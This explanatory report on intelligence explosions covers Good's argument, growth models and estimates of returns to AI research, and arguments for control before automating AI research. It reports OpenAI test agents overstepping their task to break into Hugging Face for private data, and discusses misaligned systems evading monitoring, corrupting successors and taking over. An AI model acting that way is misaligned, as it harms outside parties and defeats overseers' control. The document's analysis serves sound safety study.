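# Preventing an intelligence explosion: what would have to be understood about AI systems that improve AI

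## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that AI itself drives. AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones, and progress speeds up until years of it fit into months or less. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Few people now dispute that AI contributes to AI research. The disputed questions are whether the process reinforces itself strongly enough to keep speeding up, and whether people could still steer it if it did.

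### Good's argument

The idea comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. The machine would then be educated, taught how it was made, and asked for a larger and more economical design. By "explosive" Good meant only that science would advance far faster than it ever had, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

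The version that everyone quotes is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Each better machine is a better designer in its turn, and so on down the line.
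5. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably". He also thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most people who quote him leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

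The problem is in step 4. A better designer can do more, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, and the first three steps don't show which effect is larger. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it might fail. Suppose a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the line never gets more than about 21% above where it began. If each generation gained 10% instead, the forty-ninth would be more than a hundred times as capable as the start.

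Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it unlikely. But improvement could fade even without a ceiling that anyone could identify in advance, if each designer found slightly smaller improvements than the last. The computer scientist J. S. Hall made a related point about how the process starts. If humans can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine can presumably do the same, but it doesn't follow that either can go on improving without limit.

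Chalmers thought a weaker form of the argument survived. The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to get far past human level, not for all possible systems or forever. It can also be about programming ability instead of "intelligence", a quantity that many people doubt exists. This version works if better programmers can write systems that program better still, and if the abilities people care about rise with programming ability. Chalmers also qualified each step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to build better systems, and his examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He was inclined to think these were more serious obstacles than diminishing returns. So even a sympathetic reading of Good's argument allows that people could prevent the outcome.

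### How the idea developed

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, estimated the speed of an intelligence explosion in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the price of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, and faster still as the artificial community grew. With a constant ten million dollars a year spent on new machines, his equations reached infinity about eleven years later. He took this as a sign that the equations would break down before then, and instead estimated at least a hundredfold growth.

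The phrase "recursive self-improvement" probably comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who did much to turn Good's remark into a field of study. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons why AI might pass the human level very quickly. In a 2008 essay, *Hard Takeoff*, he compared an AI that rewrites its own methods of thought to an investor who reinvests the interest from bonds, and so gets compound growth instead of the steady growth that comes from buying bonds with a fixed salary. He expected the AI's improvement either to peter out or to go "FOOM", with little chance of anything between. But the compound-interest formula allows any rate of growth, including slow ones, so his claim that a middle course was unlikely rested only on his own judgement of how such systems behave.

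Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the size of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open question. He used the first nuclear reactor to show why the answer matters. In Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite, which went critical in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control, because a small share of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this well enough to draw out the control rod in small steps and shut the reaction down after twenty-eight minutes. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking machine. The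 returns might be below one (an "intelligence fizzle"), about one (a "combustion" resembling ordinary economic growth) or far above one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide readership. In his model, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 6* summarises, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. The "crossover" is the point at which most of that effort starts to come from the system itself. Bostrom thought that a machine at human level would probably take between minutes and years to become radically superintelligent, though he didn't rule out decades. He was relying partly on easy gains, such as buying more hardware or letting the machine read the internet. Commenters on the post objected that developers would have used up those gains on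 the way to human level. They were right about reading, at least, because today's systems take in much of the internet at the start of their training.

### How people make an AI system today

Good and Solomonoff imagined machines that nobody yet knew how to build. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by a training process rather than by hand.

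It begins when a researcher thinks of a change to the network's design, training data or training method. A full-sized test would be expensive, so the team first tries the change on small models and keeps what seems to work. The team then starts the large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the network for weeks or months until it predicts text well. Further training turns this raw predictor into something useful. One important method, described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), uses problems whose answers a computer can check. When the model gets the right answer, the training reinforces the kind of text that led to it. Finally, the developer tests what the system can do and whether it is safe to release.

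AI now plays some part in each of these steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists cases going back a decade: AI that found better procedures for training neural networks in 2016, AI that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022, and more recently AI that writes code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. AI is well suited to coding, running experiments and scoring tests because success is easy to check. The large training run depends mostly on having enough chips, and a cleverer researcher can't speed it up much once it has started.

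The most contested step is the first. Salvaggio reports a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions behind unpublished human papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and at recognizing when an approach had failed and they should start again. Salvaggio takes this as evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to research as a whole. That may be right, but the study tested only the models of one summer, so it gives little evidence of how long the gap will last.

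Two quantities recur throughout this report. *Compute* is the computing power used to train a system, run it or test research ideas. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a given level of capability requires. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. This is a narrow measure, as the paper acknowledges, because it tracks how well a model predicts text and leaves out most of what people want from a model.

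### Software, chips and money

AI can speed up its own development by more than one route, and the routes differ greatly in speed.

The shortest feedback loop runs through software. A better AI system finds a better algorithm, which makes the next system more capable or lets more copies of it run on the same chips. No new hardware has to be built. If this loop alone produced an explosion, with the stock of chips roughly fixed, it would be a software intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had this kind of fast loop in mind when he wrote of an AI that could reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

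In a second feedback loop, AI systems help develop faster chips, which then speed up the AI systems. Chalmers quotes a simple version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked obsolete. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. In practice, engineers also have to build and equip factories, manufacture the chips and install them in data centres, and faster thinking shortens only some of that work.

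The third route is money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. Solomonoff's model left this route out because it held spending constant and let only the price of computing fall. Cunningham and colleagues include it because money can relieve a shortage that would otherwise hold back the software loop. The pace of this route depends on how quickly customers adopt the product and investors provide funds, and then on the same factories.

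### Four things that people confuse

Much of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement "has begun" is about what the term means. Cunningham and colleagues found it used for so many things that they set it aside and defined narrower terms.

The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research. This is a feedback loop of a common kind, since people have always used tools to make better tools. Its effect can also be tiny. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend half a per cent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

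Full automation is a much stronger claim. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" once AI systems can independently make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers' for the same cost. A company might still employ people after that point because of regulation or habit.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress in AI keeps getting faster even though the outside inputs, human researchers and compute, are not growing. Full automation is not enough to bring this about, as a small example shows, although Good's argument in effect treats it as enough.

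If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, whether progress speeds up depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets the laboratory run twice as many artificial researchers. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each further doubling needs three times as much work as the one before. The second then takes a year and a half, because twice as many researchers face three times the work, and the third takes two and a quarter years. Progress slows even though no human is involved. If each doubling instead needed only one and a half times as much work as the last, the second would take nine months and the third less than seven, and progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

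Self-sustaining acceleration also doesn't require full automation. By definition, it only has to continue without growth in the human workforce, so a fixed team of people with ever better AI assistants could in principle be enough.

The last of the four is growth to infinity in finite time, or singular growth. In the accelerating laboratory, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and the entire infinite series adds up to four years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, but most writers don't. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defined an explosion as a rapid increase to far more than human intelligence, which doesn't require infinite growth. Growth can also accelerate without ever becoming infinite. If a training run could never take less than a month, the laboratory would speed up through its first nine doublings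 and then settle at one doubling a month, which is finite but still a four-thousandfold gain every year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity literally. In a model, it marks a date by which some factor the model leaves out must have changed the growth, and the model may still describe the years before that date quite well.

### Which "self" improves?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. A present-day AI system usually writes code and runs experiments inside a company, which uses its chips to train a new network that takes over the work, rather than rewriting itself. Ord counts both this process and a system editing its own files as recursive self-improvement. Salvaggio worries that a closed loop of this kind would stagnate, because the agents are many copies of one trained model and tend towards the same ideas. He compares them to a microphone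 picking up its own loudspeaker. The process needs a source of variety and a way to judge which changes are improvements, and people currently provide much of both.

That objection concerns how well the loop would work, and it could turn out to be wrong as models improve. But the question also affects what counts as acceleration, because whether progress is "self-sustaining" depends on which inputs lie outside the system. A new data centre is outside help if the system is only the software, but it is part of the loop if the system is the whole AI industry, including its revenue and suppliers.

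The difference between a machine changing itself and building a successor also matters for control. Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

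## Why would control have to come first?

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to tell people how to keep it under control. Many researchers now think that would be too late and that people need to know how to control such systems before handing AI research over to AI.

The fullest recent version of this argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), which treats an explosion as possible but far from certain. Some of its twenty-two authors are building the systems it warns about, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, are also authors. Toby Ord gives a similar list of dangers in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

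Put together, the argument has five premises:

- Capability could rise faster than safety research, law and institutions can respond.
- Each new system could be such a leap that society never gets to learn from systems of middling power.
- People would drop out of the research and lose the skill to find its faults.
- A small lead over rivals could become a decisive one.
- Measures that people devise only after the process starts would come too late.

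Some of these are much better supported than others, and a reader can accept one without the rest.

### Ten times as fast

The argument holds even if growth stays finite and stops accelerating. Ord considers a case in which AI makes AI research ten times as fast and changes nothing else about the growth curve. Each year then brings what would have been a decade of progress. If a company released a new model every four months, each would be more than three years ahead of the last, measured at today's pace. If a law took three years to pass, AI would make thirty years' worth of progress in that time.

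Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, extra research effort kept paying off as it has in the past, and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of today's advances would then take about five weeks. Any of those conditions could fail, but even at three times today's speed, the same law would arrive nine years' worth of progress late.

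### Would defence speed up too?

The first premise is about relative speeds, because a faster pace would matter much less if AI sped up safety research, lawmaking and public understanding as much as everything else. Ord expects AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. The last two depend on people talking to each other and changing their minds, and it's hard to see AI making that ten times as fast.

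Chan and colleagues give the example that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads unaided, but somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. A model that can help design a pathogen might also arrive before adequate safeguards against its misuse. In computer security, attack and defence both happen mostly in software, so AI could speed up both, although defenders may still have to wait for their own organisations to act. The premise is therefore strong for biology and weaker for computer security.

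People can also speed up defence. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends bringing forward AI tools that would help people anticipate problems, make better decisions and negotiate. It notes that one group can often speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require everyone to agree.

This is a good reason to build such tools, but it only partly answers the premise. The same AI researchers could work on safety or on making the next model more capable, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to favour capability. People would also need a way to judge the quality of the safety research that AI produced. Even with better forecasts and faster negotiations, vaccines would still have to be manufactured.

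### Learning from weaker systems

People usually learn to make a technology safe by seeing how earlier versions fail. Ord worries that bigger jumps between releases would take away the chance to do this with AI.

At the current pace, people get warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went outside their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Most of these aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI had also paused training for the second time since July.

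Companies can notice trouble and respond to it, but this takes time. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and outside investigators published their report on it in August. If AI progress were ten times faster, that month would bring ten months' worth of progress, and the company might have replaced the agents twice before anyone read the report.

Chan and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. AI may surpass people in narrow fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. There is some evidence for this. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, yet in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 was still failing some research debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers could complete.

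But AI research may itself be one of the narrow fields. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate it before most other work, because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. If so, an AI system could become very good at building AI while still mediocre at many other things. Its successors might then improve at everything else too quickly for anyone to benefit from the period when AI was good at only some things.

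### The case against building it at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods and understanding to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They want governments to stop all research that could lead to it.

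Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their reasoning. Developers grow an AI system more than they design it. They know how to run the training, but they can't predict what the system will do from the billions of numbers that result, much as parents can't predict a child's behaviour from its DNA. Training a system to succeed also tends to make it act as though it wants things. A chess program, for example, protects its queen because that helps it win. The wants that training produces may not be the ones the developers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people also came to crave ice cream. A superintelligence with strange aims would have little use for people and would win any conflict with them.

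Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the problem is impossible to solve, but they conclude that it is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". According to Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the task is difficult because it may be "one-strike-and-you're-out". People can safely test only a system that is too weak to kill them, and methods that work on it may fail on a system that is strong enough. The book compares this to a spacecraft that engineers can test only on Earth but that has to work near Mars.

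Kraus finds this frightening but unproven. AI developers can stop training, run tests and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. A misaligned system, meaning one with aims its developers didn't intend, would still have to get past monitoring, security and possibly other AI systems before it could overthrow anyone. Most importantly, Kraus sees no reason to expect a sudden jump from the last system that is safe to study to the first that is too dangerous to get wrong. If capability rises in small steps, each system can help people test and improve the methods for the next.

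I think this last objection is correct for slow progress, but it gets weaker as progress speeds up.

The size of the steps depends on how much capability changes between rounds of testing. Even perfectly smooth progress would look discontinuous to testers who saw only one system for every three years' worth of it.

### People dropping out of the work

As AI takes over more of the research, Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in it. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, but once AI matches expert researchers, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million of them, assuming running costs like today's. With a thousand or more artificial researchers for every human one, people could check only a small sample of the work. They would have to rely on other AI systems to check the rest, and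 nobody yet knows how to make those checks reliable. Mistakes could also carry over from one system to the next, and a misaligned system might deliberately corrupt its successors.

The claim about expertise is plausible, but Chan and colleagues present it as a possibility and give no evidence that it has happened. It also depends on companies, which could keep people in charge of the important decisions and have them continue to do some research by hand. Companies that did this would lose some of the speed they hoped to gain from automation.

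### When a small lead grows

Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and each speeds up tenfold when it reaches a certain point. By the time the second company reaches that point, the first is ahead by as much progress as it would have made in five years at its original pace. Ord therefore thinks self-improvement would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

Chan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. The checks that states, companies and branches of government place on each other work only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack first. Within a country, a leader who could automate key state functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

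The main reply is that technology spreads. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is short at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, four months would bring as much progress as more than three years do now. The spread of technology would also help only if developers kept releasing their models, and a company has good reason to keep a system that speeds up its own research to itself. Faster progress could still increase stability in fields where defence has the advantage.

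### How fast would the world change?

A company could make its research ten times as fast without speeding up anything else as much. Scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers to find specialised materials, and regulators to approve the results. Chan and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster and more efficient. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First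 Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. All three also doubt that AI research is close to full automation, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote on open-ended research tasks.

Their practical conclusion differs from that of Chan and colleagues. Because they expect capable models to remain widely available, they put more weight on resilience (society's ability to withstand harm) than on slowing AI down. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but that defending the status quo for its own sake has drawbacks, such as keeping out self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

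Kapoor and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both think institutions change slowly. For Kapoor and colleagues this limits how fast AI can change the world, while for Chan and colleagues it limits how fast the world can protect itself. Which of them is right about a particular danger depends on whether the harm has to pass through a slow institution. Harm from a new drug does, but harm from a cyberattack doesn't, and Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be harmed by them. An intelligence explosion that ran on software inside one company wouldn't have to wait for outside customers either.

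Adoption is not always slow, either. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is already becoming part of the core of American critical infrastructure, faster than people can guard against the risks.

Other critics reject the whole idea. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, traces the debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls the dream's continuing influence a scandal. But Good made the argument three decades earlier, and its origins don't determine whether it is true.

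### The cost of waiting

An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so waiting for better control could delay them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Roughly 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence could save even a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths.

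Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary ageing and disease. He finds that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if someone has 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, a gamble with a 97% chance of immediate death would still raise their life expectancy to 42 years.

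Such a calculation counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom stresses that it leaves out other important considerations, such as reducing existential risk, that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Anyone who gives weight to future generations, or who objects to some people risking everyone else's lives, will accept much less risk.

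But Bostrom's argument also gives a reason to want control. In many of his models, the best plan is to move quickly to the point where AI has the capability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls ["swift to harbor, slow to berth"](). That plan works only if people can stop the process when they reach that point. If AI systems were improving themselves faster than anyone could keep up with, people might have no chance to pause.

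### Why not wait and see?

Chan and colleagues argue against waiting for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion before preparing for one. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so they would come too late if work on them began only when the dangerous capabilities arrived. According to Parekh, governments had mostly been debating, drafting and waiting up to September 2026.

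Perhaps people could leave some of the problems to more capable AI later on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers when this would work, assuming the later AI is on humanity's side. It would not work for problems that arise early, opportunities that close early, decisions that set precedents, or measures that take a long time to put in place. Controlling the first automated researchers is one of the earliest problems, and it would arise before people had a trustworthy AI system to leave it to.

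People who prepare early may prepare for the wrong thing. A rule that fits today's models could be useless or harmful in two years. That is a reason to start with preparations that would help in many futures, such as finding out what is happening inside AI companies.

### What AI researchers think

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews on these questions with 25 researchers, those who agreed out of 182 invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

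Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews they said that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Concentration of power came up in only six. The first premise of the argument therefore had much wider support than the one about small leads, though interviewees may not have thought to mention the latter.

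Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 of those 16 must still have rated the risk as severe and urgent. This makes sense if, as Ord argues, a large speed-up would be dangerous even without an explosion.

Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep the models for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Participants disagreed about fixed limits that should trigger a strong response, but almost all favoured more transparency.

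Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, and said they discussed the subject regularly at work. Academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, and most of those who had little concern about the risk were academics. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

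The two sides explained their disagreement differently, and neither explanation shows who is right. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate to please investors, and that people who believe in fast progress are more likely to join those companies.

The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the risk seriously. Most people invited didn't take part, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, which also funded the study. One author did the main analysis alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

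The interviews also took place before the advances of 2026. Participants spoke of AI that could do one- or two-hour software tasks, and several proposed 40-hour tasks as a milestone. A year later, Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. This supports the company researchers' forecast. It doesn't resolve the PhD student's doubt that AI could produce the rare idea that changes a field, because even human experts can rarely recognise such an idea in advance.

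## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

Economists have a model for quantifying technical doubts about explosive growth. In this model, better AI adds to the research workforce, but each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the ratio of two quantities, and several researchers have tried to estimate that ratio from the history of software.

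### A model from economics

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is a single equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and E is research effort, which for now means the number of researchers. (The full equation also has a constant that sets the units.)

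λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually they achieve less than that, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes" effect.

β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which economists call the "fishing-out" effect. It is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A. That gives the growth rate, meaning the proportion by which efficiency improves in a given time:

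growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles. AI research has already used up some of its easy gains, which came from discoveries that can only be made once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data.

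So whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth in efficiency. To keep the growth rate steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or r.

In the United States, for example, research effort grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). Dividing productivity growth by the growth in research effort gives an r of about 0.27, so each doubling of research effort went with a rise in productivity of only about 21%.

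### When AI does all the research

Human researchers take decades to raise and train, but artificial ones need only chips to run on. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to efficiency, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The power to which A is now raised, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent, p. Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

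growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If they are equal, growth is steady.

Saying that λ is larger than β is the same as saying that λ/β is above 1, and also the same as saying that 1 + λ − β is above 1. So "r above 1" and "p above 1" are the same condition. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, which makes it easy to misread next to papers that use r for the ratio.)

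Progress speeds up if doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, because the laboratory can then more than double its workforce again. In the example of the automated laboratory where each doubling of efficiency needed three times as much work as the last, λ is 1 and β is about 1.6, so r is about 0.6 and progress fades. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as much work as the last, β is about 0.6 and r is about 1.7, so progress speeds up.

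### One case that speeds up and one that fades

Chan and colleagues give an example where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, both averages of historical estimates. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone are making training more efficient.

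Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

If a laboratory starts at the same pace but has λ = 0.7 and β = 1.0, then λ − β is −0.3 and each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last.

| | Speeds up | Fades |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| r | 1.39 | 0.70 |
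| p | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10.3 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
| All nine | about 17 months | about 107 months |

(r and p match in this table only because β is 1 or very close to it.)

Both laboratories end up 512 times as efficient as they began. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this would have taken about three and a half years. The accelerating laboratory does it in less than a year and a half, and the fading one takes nearly nine years. Progress slows in the fading laboratory but doesn't stop. A company whose AI became 500 times as efficient in nine years, with no human researchers, would still have changed a great deal, but people would have had far more time to respond.

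In the model, the accelerating laboratory would reach infinity less than two months after its ninth doubling. But each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, so the model is more believable for the first few doublings than for later ones.

The 17-month figure also depends heavily on the starting pace. If the first doubling took nine months, as in the GPT-2 figures, every time in the table would double, and the tenfold pace would arrive after nearly three years. But the example also assumes that a newly automated laboratory starts at today's pace, and the sudden arrival of millions of artificial researchers might speed up the work immediately.

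### Estimates of r

No fully automated AI laboratory exists yet, so researchers estimate r from fields in which humans did the work, by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast the research effort grew.

The best records come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish their code and tests. Erdil and colleagues followed it from 2013 to 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes, and efficiency by how much computing time each gain in playing strength was worth. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold, but close enough that the true value could be above it.

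They also studied four fields with much poorer data: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), linear programming, and programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For each, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years. All four central estimates were above 1, but none was precise enough to rule out a value below 1.

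People have drawn different conclusions from this study. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary from Epoch AI, where the study's three authors worked, gives chess the most weight because its data are best. It concludes that the evidence for an explosion from software alone is not strong. But *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model of how automation might affect the economy, took a value of about 1.25 from the same study. The loop speeds up at that value but fades at the chess estimate of 0.83. Which value to use depends on whether improving a chess program is a good guide to improving AI.

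In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more inclined to expect acceleration, arguing that software progress could plausibly keep speeding up after full automation even if the hardware stayed the same. They compared how quickly software efficiency had doubled in several fields with how quickly the inputs had grown, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4, which is above the central estimate for chess even at the low end.

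Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models, the most relevant case, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in a field each year, using the online catalogue OpenAlex. They measured efficiency using published estimates of how fast the field's software had improved. These estimates gave one average trend per field rather than a yearly record, so they used a Bayesian method, starting with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and giving more weight to those that fitted the trend.

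Their central estimates of r, with 90% credible intervals, were:

- **Language models:** 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21)
- **Computer vision:** 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09)
- **Reinforcement learning:** about 1.2 (0.38 to 2.71)

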